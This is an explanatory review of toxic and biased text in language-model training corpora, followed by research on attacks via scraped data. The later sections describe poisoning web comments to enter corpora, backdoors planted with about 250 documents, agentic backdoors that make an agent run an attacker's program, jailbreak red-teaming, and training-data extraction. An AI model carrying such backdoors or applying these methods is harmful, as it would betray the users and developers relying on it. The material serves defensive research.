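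In its model card for GPT-2, OpenAI recommends against deploying the model in systems that interact with people until someone has studied the relevant biases. Hugging Face quotes this advice on its own page for the model and adds that the training data contains "a lot of unfiltered content from the internet, which is far from neutral". When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it also wrote that researchers still needed standards for studying bias.

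A year later, OpenAI concluded from its tests of GPT-3 that models trained on the internet reproduce the internet's biases. It warned that biased output could entrench stereotypes and demean the people it describes.

Meta built OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3. *OPT* (2022) reports that the model has a "high propensity to generate toxic language and reinforce harmful stereotypes", even when the prompt is relatively innocuous. Meta's researchers chose not to apply known methods for reducing toxicity because their main goal was replication. They called the technology premature for commercial deployment and gave access only to researchers, under a non-commercial licence.

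On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, OPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. Meta's researchers suspected that unmoderated social media posts in the training data had made OPT more familiar with toxic language, and so more likely both to write it and to detect it. They did not retrain OPT without those posts to test this. The later experiments by Longpre and colleagues fit this explanation, since filtering out toxic documents made models less likely to write toxic text and worse at detecting it.

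Meta's researchers gave a similar explanation for OPT's results on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping. Reddit posts were one of OPT's main sources, and an earlier study had found more stereotypes and discriminatory text on Reddit than in corpora such as Wikipedia. But on StereoSet, another stereotype test, OPT's overall stereotype score was 59.9 and GPT-3's was 60.8 (lower is better), and the two had identical scores for religion. The Reddit posts may therefore have less effect than the CrowS-Pairs results suggest.

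The paper's researchers also criticized common practice, writing that developers "feed the model with as much data as possible" and select very little within each dataset. They called for more scrutiny of training data, including their own.

### Llama 2 and the decision not to filter

In 2022, Meta's researchers thought that a model's familiarity with toxic text might or might not be desirable. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers treated it as a reason not to filter. They excluded some sites with a lot of personal information but did no additional filtering, because they wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech and wanted to avoid "accidental demographic erasure", the unintended loss of text about particular groups. They also argued that safety training would then need fewer examples. Because they had not filtered further, they warned that nobody should deploy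 the base model without significant safety tuning.

Retraining experiments by Longpre and colleagues and an audit of C4's word list by Dodge and colleagues provide good support for the first two reasons. The third has weaker support. Meta's developers cite three papers for it, but two of them, one by Welbl and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues, are mainly about the side effects of detoxification. The developers also say they observed the benefit themselves, but they give no comparison alongside the claim.

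The developers measured how much toxic text they had kept. They ran a version of the HateBERT classifier on a tenth of the English corpus, scoring each line and averaging the scores for each document. About 0.2% of documents averaged 0.5 or more, which the developers described as a small amount of toxicity.

Averaging makes Meta's 0.2% figure low. Suppose a page has 20 lines, and one scores 0.99 while the others score 0.01. The page's average is about 0.06, so it counts as clean. Half of the lines would have to score 0.99 for the average to reach 0.5. Elazar and colleagues counted a page as toxic if it had even one toxic sentence, and got much higher figures for C4 and OpenWebText. Meta's figure is therefore not evidence that Llama 2's corpus was cleaner than either.

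Meta's developers also counted mentions of different groups. Of the documents with gender pronouns (a category that included "they"), 50.7% contained "he" or a related form and 28.5% contained "she" or a related form. The developers thought this might lead the model to learn less about contexts that mention women and to write "he" more often. However, "female" appeared in more documents than "male", perhaps because writers are more likely to specify a person's sex when the person is a woman.

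Among documents that mention religion, 33.2% contained "Christian", 15.4% "Catholic" and 13.0% "Jewish". The other two terms in the top five were "religious" and "spiritual", so "Muslim" was less common than any of these. The counts show which groups the corpus mentions less often, but not how the text portrays each group, which was the most troubling aspect of the word associations in The Pile.

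The base Llama 2 models did no better than their competitors on ToxiGen, and Meta's developers speculated that this might be because they had not aggressively filtered the training data. Their results can't confirm this, since the table shows only the percentage of toxic outputs for each model they tested.

| Model family | Smallest | Next size | Next size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT | 22.32 (7B) | 22.61 (30B) | | |
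| Falcon | 14.53 (7B) | 23.44 (40B) | | |
| Llama 1 | 23.00 (7B) | 23.08 (13B) | 22.57 (33B) | 21.77 (65B) |
| Llama 2 | 21.25 (7B) | 26.10 (13B) | 21.19 (34B) | 24.60 (70B) |

The two Falcon models differ by almost nine percentage points, more than any two of the other models do. Falcon's developers used a blocklist of web addresses, but the larger Falcon still produced more toxic text than two of the unfiltered Llama 2 models. Something besides filtering evidently has a large effect on the results of this test.

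In its datasheet for FineWeb, Hugging Face says it tried to reduce toxic and sexual content by blocking web addresses, but that a significant number of documents could still be toxic or harmful. It also warns that FineWeb may reproduce any harmful biases typical of the web.

### Which warnings are about security

Developers and journalists often use "safety" and "security" interchangeably. Strictly, a security concern involves an adversary who makes a system reveal, learn or do something its operator meant to prevent. A chatbot that insults a polite user or a model that assumes every doctor is a man has a fault, but nobody has attacked it.

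The table sorts the developers' warnings by this test.

| Concern | Developers and models | Security in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive output without provocation | EleutherAI (GPT-J), Meta (OPT) | No |
| Offensive output that hostile users provoke | OpenAI (GPT-2), Meta (OPT, Llama 2) | Yes |
| Use for harassment, fraud or propaganda | OpenAI (GPT-2, GPT-3) | Only in a broad sense |
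| Unfair treatment of groups | OpenAI (GPT-2, GPT-3), Meta (OPT, Llama 2), EleutherAI (The Pile), Hugging Face (FineWeb) | No |
| Personal data in the corpus | EleutherAI (The Pile), Meta (Llama 2), Hugging Face (FineWeb) | Only if an attacker extracts it |
| Planted text | OpenAI (GPT-2) | Yes |

Misuse is the borderline case, because someone who runs a propaganda campaign with a language model threatens the public, but the model is working as designed. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications", including fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media. It also considered spam and phishing that year, and its GPT-3 paper lists fraudulent essays and the abuse of legal and government processes as well.

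Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They divided possible attackers into unskilled individuals, people who could build a tool such as a spambot, and well-funded groups, such as those backed by states. They found people discussing misuse but little sign that anyone had the skill or plans to carry it out, and acknowledged that they could not observe state-backed groups well. OpenAI published the full model after nine months of releasing larger and larger versions.

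Most of these misuses have little to do with offensive training data. A good phishing email is polite, and a model trained only on courteous text could write one. Removing slurs from a corpus might make abuse somewhat harder to automate, but it wouldn't help against fraud or fake news.

Hostile prompts are a more direct concern. Solaiman and colleagues warned of "malicious prompts and context forcing". Context forcing means giving the model a long passage to steer the style and topic of what follows. Meta's researchers, citing earlier work by others, wrote of OPT that "adversarial prompts are trivial to find". Their own dialogue tests suggest that an attacker would need little skill. On a scale where lower is better, OPT's replies scored 0.283 for adversarial messages and 0.567 for messages in the unsafe category, compared with 0.033 for safe ones.

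Meta hired annotators to attack the chat version of Llama 2 with tricks such as misspellings, false premises, role play and languages other than English. It then trained the model on safer answers to the same prompts. Meta's developers thought that training on human judgements might also make the model more robust to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

Developers have discussed personal data mostly as a privacy issue. Meta used none of its own users' data for Llama 2 and excluded sites known for holding a lot of personal information, though Soldaini and colleagues point out that Meta did not disclose which sites. Hugging Face masked email addresses and public IP addresses in FineWeb. These precautions reduce what a model could leak, but neither developer presented them as a defence against someone trying to extract training data. Gao and colleagues cited a 2020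 paper on extracting training data from language models, but as evidence that models can learn from a small number of examples.

Only OpenAI's account of GPT-2 mentions text planted in training data. In it, Solaiman and colleagues warned that unskilled attackers "may attempt to alter training data to bias a language model". Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that based its replies on its exchanges with Twitter users. Trolls sent it offensive phrases until it began to post offensive tweets, and Microsoft withdrew it and apologised.

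They judged this kind of attack unlikely to work on GPT-2, because OpenAI was releasing a trained model and not a complete service like Tay. This is a good reason to think that users could not corrupt the model by talking to it, but it does not rule out someone planting a page on the web before a developer collects it, which later security experiments have studied. OpenAI had selected GPT-2's training pages partly by votes on Reddit, where anyone can open an account.

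In these warnings, developers do not describe profanity, slurs or biased portrayals in training data as security vulnerabilities in themselves. Meta's researchers came closest with OPT. They suspected that toxic training text made the model more likely to write toxic text, and they warned that hostile users could easily provoke it. Together, these concerns suggest that offensive data lets attackers draw more offensive text out of a model, but the researchers did not test that link.

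### Fifty-five technical reports

Such detailed admissions are not typical. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and datasets, starting mainly from models that ranked highly on six leaderboards. They searched each report for terms such as "filter", "toxic", "bias" and "hate", and sorted what they found into eight strategies.

| Strategy | What the developers do | Examples |
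|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only established sources, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Pick web pages by a simple rule, such as votes on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality filtering | Drop pages that differ too much from a reference collection | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Score text for toxicity and remove the worst | Qwen, Dolma |
| Rules | Remove text that matches a word list or another fixed rule | C4, Falcon |
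| Address blocklist | Remove pages from listed sites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Ask people to choose sources or label harmful text | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Filter or label text according to an internal policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |

The first three strategies select good text and reduce harm only as a side effect. That effect may be small, since the quality filters in Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment kept most of the sentences that other tools had flagged. A developer that reports only quality filtering has therefore revealed little about how it treats hate speech.

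Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a filtering strategy for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral and Amazon's Nova. The developers may well have filtered their data without describing it.

The survey also describes how developers' reporting on harmful text has changed. The developers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful text in pretraining data. Later developers described their filters in detail and sometimes released them, along with datasheets and model cards. More recent reports often keep the format of these documents but contain only general statements. Google's report on Gemma, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". That description doesn't show what Google counted as harmful, how much it removed, or how much of that was merely badly written. Google's statement about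 Gemini is just as general and refers to filtering "based on our policies".

Stranisci and Hardmeier credit an influential 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues with starting the more open period, and give C4 as an example. But Google's engineers applied C4's word list in 2019, so the 2021 paper can't have prompted it. Choosing models from leaderboards may also exaggerate the trend. If commercial products have replaced research models at the top, part of the change comes from who builds the leading models, since a company selling a product has more reason to keep its methods secret.

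In 2023, Meta explained why it had left toxic text in Llama 2's corpus, how it had measured that text and what it thought the consequences were. Soldaini and colleagues still found the information on Llama 2's pretraining data limited, though Meta had provided considerably more than most of the companies in the survey.

### Open projects and disclosure rules since 2025

Most of the commercial documents in the survey date from 2023 and 2024. Recent open projects such as Olmo 3 and Apertus give much more detail, including how their filters work and how much they remove. Outsiders can test such a filter or dispute its threshold, as Dodge and colleagues did with C4's word list, but Google's sentence on Gemma includes no details they could test.

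Openness about sources does not guarantee less offensive text. EleutherAI limited the Common Pile to text that is free to use, which answered an objection about copyright, but old books and government records can be free to use and still contain many slurs. The Congressional Record, which EleutherAI once excluded for its racism, is largely in the public domain.

Scandals have not always led developers to disclose more, either. When xAI explained Grok's July 2025 posts, it gave no figures for hateful text in the training data, so outsiders could not check Musk's complaint about "garbage" in the underlying model.

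Two laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must use a European Commission template that covers the main sources, including the web domains that supplied the most text, and the steps taken to keep out illegal content. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the sources and types of data, any cleaning or processing, and whether the data includes personal information.

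Neither law requires developers to report how much profanity or hate speech is left in a corpus, or how the corpus portrays women or religious groups. Some hate speech is illegal in EU countries, so it falls under the template's question about illegal content. A developer could probably comply with both laws without mentioning swearing or lopsided portrayals, which are mostly legal.

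## Security experiments on scraped data

In their documents, developers raise concerns about three kinds of attack: planting text in training data, extracting personal data from a model, and writing hostile prompts. In the first, which researchers call data poisoning, an attacker puts text where a crawler will collect it, so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The text can be polite, so filters built to catch slurs and pornography may do little to stop it.

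### Comments planted on web pages

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning web-scale training data was practical, partly because an attacker could alter well-known sources such as Wikipedia. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Ai2's Dolma 3. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues asked whether an attacker could instead reach training data through the comment sections of ordinary web pages. They split the chance that a planted comment ends up in a corpus into three parts:

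P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

Comments appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release, and text extraction kept 71.9% of those comments. Dolma 3's filters let through 5.5% of the pages. Rules about length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8%, the English filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives an estimate of 0.13% for the share of pages with comments that survive both extraction and filtering.

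Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. The filters accept or reject whole pages, and the planted comments averaged fewer than 38 words, so the rest of the page presumably determines whether a comment gets through.

The 0.13% estimate comes from a simulation. To avoid harming real websites, the researchers replaced comments in archived copies of pages instead of posting on live sites. The estimate therefore doesn't account for spam filters, moderators or the chance that no crawler visits after the comment appears. It also includes every page with comments, although in a separate count only 23% of such pages accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and they passed the filters at the same rate, the estimate would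 fall to about 0.03%.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, about 75 million pages in a crawl the size of November 2026's. The 0.13% is also a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's percentage is a share of a filtered corpus, so the planted share of the finished corpus could be higher than 0.13%.

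Attackers could not use advertisements to insert text into Common Crawl's data. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because Common Crawl saves each page before its advertisements load.

### Planted text that crawlers have already collected

Some campaigners now plant text outside of experiments. Poison Fountain, which launched around the start of 2026, supplies website owners with faulty code and text to serve to AI companies' crawlers. The aim stated on its website is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. Other website owners use crawler traps, programs that occupy crawlers with endless pages of generated nonsense.

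Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, looked for this material in Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026. They found 564 distinct documents: 495 from a trap called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's homemade trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. They also searched two 2025 crawls in FineWeb, with over 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. The page describes the Red Sox playing the Dutch, and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

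These numbers are tiny for an archive of billions of pages, and all 564 documents came from sites run by the tools' developers. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material. They showed that planted text can get into a widely used corpus, but not that anyone has damaged a model this way.

Researchers also tested whether filters can tell faulty text from sound text. Human annotators found errors in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code. The filters for StarCoder2, an open coding model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

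Results for Poison Fountain's prose varied more. C4's filters kept 50.8% of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and those of DCLM, another open corpus, kept 0.1%. DCLM's filters also kept only 0.2% of genuine technical documentation, so they were reacting to the format of the text rather than its errors. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu gave Poison Fountain's prose a slightly higher average score for educational value than ordinary FineWeb text (1.21 against 1.14).

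### How many documents are enough

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker planting a backdoor controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested a fixed number of documents instead (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

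They pretrained 72 models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger, which is fairly harmless and easy to measure. It worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but with 100 it did not work reliably at any size.

In the main comparison, a model with *N* parameters trained on about 20*N* tokens. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the training data was 420,000 / 20*N*, which is 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text, but this did not weaken the effect. If 250 documents were also enough for a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the planted text would make up one token in 14 million.

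That extrapolation goes well beyond the experiment. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not put the pretrained models through realistic later training. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

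Anthropic argues that attackers are limited less by the number of documents they need than by the difficulty of getting any into the corpus. At Graf and colleagues' estimate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus, and most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. But it is risky to combine this estimate with Souly and colleagues' figure of 250, because their documents averaged 1,680 tokens, much of it gibberish that followed the trigger. A short comment on an otherwise normal page gives a model far less to learn from, so 250 comments might not be enough.

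### Whether later training removes the effect

Graf and colleagues planted opinions about brands in training data, for example that Citroën is better than Renault, and trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They compared the probability each model assigned to a sentence favouring the planted brand and to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models preferred the planted brand than clean models did. The poisoning rates are shares of training tokens.

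| Model size | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | After instruction training, 0.001% | After instruction training, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the lower rate, the effect on base models grew with model size. The larger models trained on more text, so the same percentage gave them more planted text, from about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model to 520,000 for the largest. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the absolute amount matters. Training the models to follow instructions then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger ones. The remaining differences of two or three points were measured on only 20 held-out questions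 for each pair of brands.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on FineWeb text, 0.1% of which was planted to create a backdoor. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine. After all the later training, it worked on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

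A prompt counts as a success in these figures if at least one of 32 attempts worked. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 92.7% success rate would mean a 7.9% chance per attempt. The average chance could be higher, because some prompts may work nearly every time and others hardly ever. A second, more unusual trigger worked on 10.5% of prompts for the largest model, which could mean an average chance as low as 0.35% per attempt.

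The attack also needed far more planted text than Souly and colleagues used. At 0.1%, the corpus contained about 500,000 planted documents. With 2,500 planted documents and the weaker trigger, the backdoor still worked on 1.4% of prompts. However, that result comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many planted documents had a lower rate of 0.8%.

It makes sense that an opinion about cars would fade while a backdoor survives. Instruction training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which can easily shift how a model compares two brands. A trigger never appears in clean training data, so nothing there corrects the model's response to it. If that explanation is right, later training offers some protection against propaganda but much less against hidden commands. The two studies measured success very differently, so the real gap may be smaller than the difference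 in percentages.

### Possible defences

Planted text is easiest to detect when it looks strange. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier marked every planted text as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them.

Rewriting pages with a language model, which some developers do to improve web data, could remove more planted text. When Graf and colleagues tested this, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and an artificial trigger in 6.7%, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting as a defence against poisoning. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that it would work well against backdoors that rely on odd strings but badly against fluent false claims.

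Developers could also check whether text is correct, but automated checks are not yet dependable. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the annotators themselves.

Other defences rely on where the text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately from the main page, and compare copies of a page from different dates to spot additions. Site owners could require accounts and limit how fast people can post. Removing all comments would be simple, but it would remove much of the informal writing in a corpus, including writing in dialects that are already scarce.

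Hu and colleagues favour a check on the agent itself that inspects commands before they run and asks a person to approve risky ones. This works even if nobody finds the planted text.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

Elazar and colleagues searched ten corpora for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They checked 100 random matches of each kind by hand where they could, to estimate how many were genuine. The table gives their estimates for six of the corpora, with rates per million tokens calculated from the size of each corpus.

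| Corpus | Email addresses | Genuine in the check | Email addresses per million tokens | Phone numbers | Genuine in the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mC4, English part | 201 million | 92% | 74 | 4 billion | 66% |
| OSCAR | 62.8 million | 100% | 132 | 107 million | 91% |
| RedPajama | 35.2 million | 100% | 34 | 70.2 million | 94% |
| The Pile | 19.8 million | 43% | 69 | 38 million | 65% |
| C4 | 7.6 million | 99% | 49 | 19.7 million | 92% |
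| OpenWebText | 364,000 | 99% | 47 | 533,000 | 87% |

The English part of mC4 has by far the most personal data of these three kinds, even relative to its size, mostly because of its phone numbers. OSCAR has nearly twice as many email addresses per token as mC4. IP addresses were the hardest to identify, and only 30–56% of the matches for them were genuine in the six corpora in the table.

The counts do not show how many people's data was found, because a company's address may appear on thousands of pages and more than 60% of the documents in The Pile are duplicates. But the search covered only three kinds of data with recognisable formats, so it could not find a home address or a sentence that names someone and describes an illness.

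An address in a corpus becomes a security problem only if someone can get it out of the model. Altemir Marinas and colleagues recount that researchers showed in 2021 that they could extract names, phone numbers and email addresses in GPT-2's training text from the model. GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse such requests. The experiment proves that a model can memorise personal data, but neither it nor the corpus counts show how often current chatbots would reveal it. Elazar and colleagues cite research that links repeated text in training data to memorisation, although some later results conflict with it.

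### Extremists and harassers

The early tests of GPT-3 mostly used neutral prompts, so they do not show what a determined extremist could have got from it. Kilcher's 4chan bots and the antisemitic scripts that chatbots wrote for the ADL come closer to hostile use. They show that models can supply hateful text to someone who wants it, but not how often extremists or harassers ask for it, or whether a model saves them much effort when so much hateful text is already online to copy.

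### What offensive text has to do with security

Profanity and planted text both get into a corpus because developers collect billions of pages that nobody has read. But an abundance of slurs doesn't show that a corpus contains planted text, and a corpus without a single swearword could still contain 250 planted documents.

People who discuss planting text are not especially abusive either. Zhang and colleagues studied 25 Reddit communities and found that 27.4% of users who posted about actions against AI, such as blocking crawlers or poisoning data, had also posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of all users. Most of the difference arose because these users posted more. After adjusting for that and for each user's main community, their odds of toxic posting were about 30% lower. A developer who excluded abusive users would therefore still include most of the people interested in poisoning.

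A profanity filter can remove planted text only by accident, when the page around it contains a banned word. C4's word list removed about 8% of pages. If planted comments were on a typical mix of pages, the list would raise the number of pages an attacker had to try from about 190,000 to 210,000. To stop the attack, a filter would have to reduce the planted documents to 100, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiment. That means catching 60% of 250 documents, or 96% if an attacker gets 2,500 past the other filters.

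Bias is more closely connected to poisoning. The comments about Citroën and Renault worked as lopsided web text does, by making one kind of sentence more common than another. Someone could use the same approach to make a model associate a religious group with crime, and the resulting bias would look just like one learned from ordinary news reports. Graf and colleagues tested only companies and their products, so it is unknown how well this would work on a subject the web already discusses at length.

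Some slanted publishing already happens on a large scale. Altemir Marinas and colleagues mention Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and flooded search results and crawlers with pro-Kremlin material. Such propaganda can be written without slurs, and a toxicity classifier would be unlikely to flag it.

Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily fill the available text in a language with little of it online. The Swiss German text that Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed is 113 megabytes, compared with 634 gigabytes for German, so the same planted articles would make up about 5,600 times as large a share of the Swiss German text. It is less certain whether a larger share matters for backdoors, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents mattered much more than their share.

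None of these experiments shows that profane or biased training text by itself makes a model easier to attack. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' retraining experiment, in which adding 4chan posts did not make automated attacks noticeably more successful. More slurs in the training data may well mean more slurs in the output of a successful attack, but that is separate from how easily the attack succeeds. To test whether offensive text makes attacks easier, researchers would have to train two models on the same corpus, one with its offensive text and one without, give both the same safety training, and attack them in the same way.
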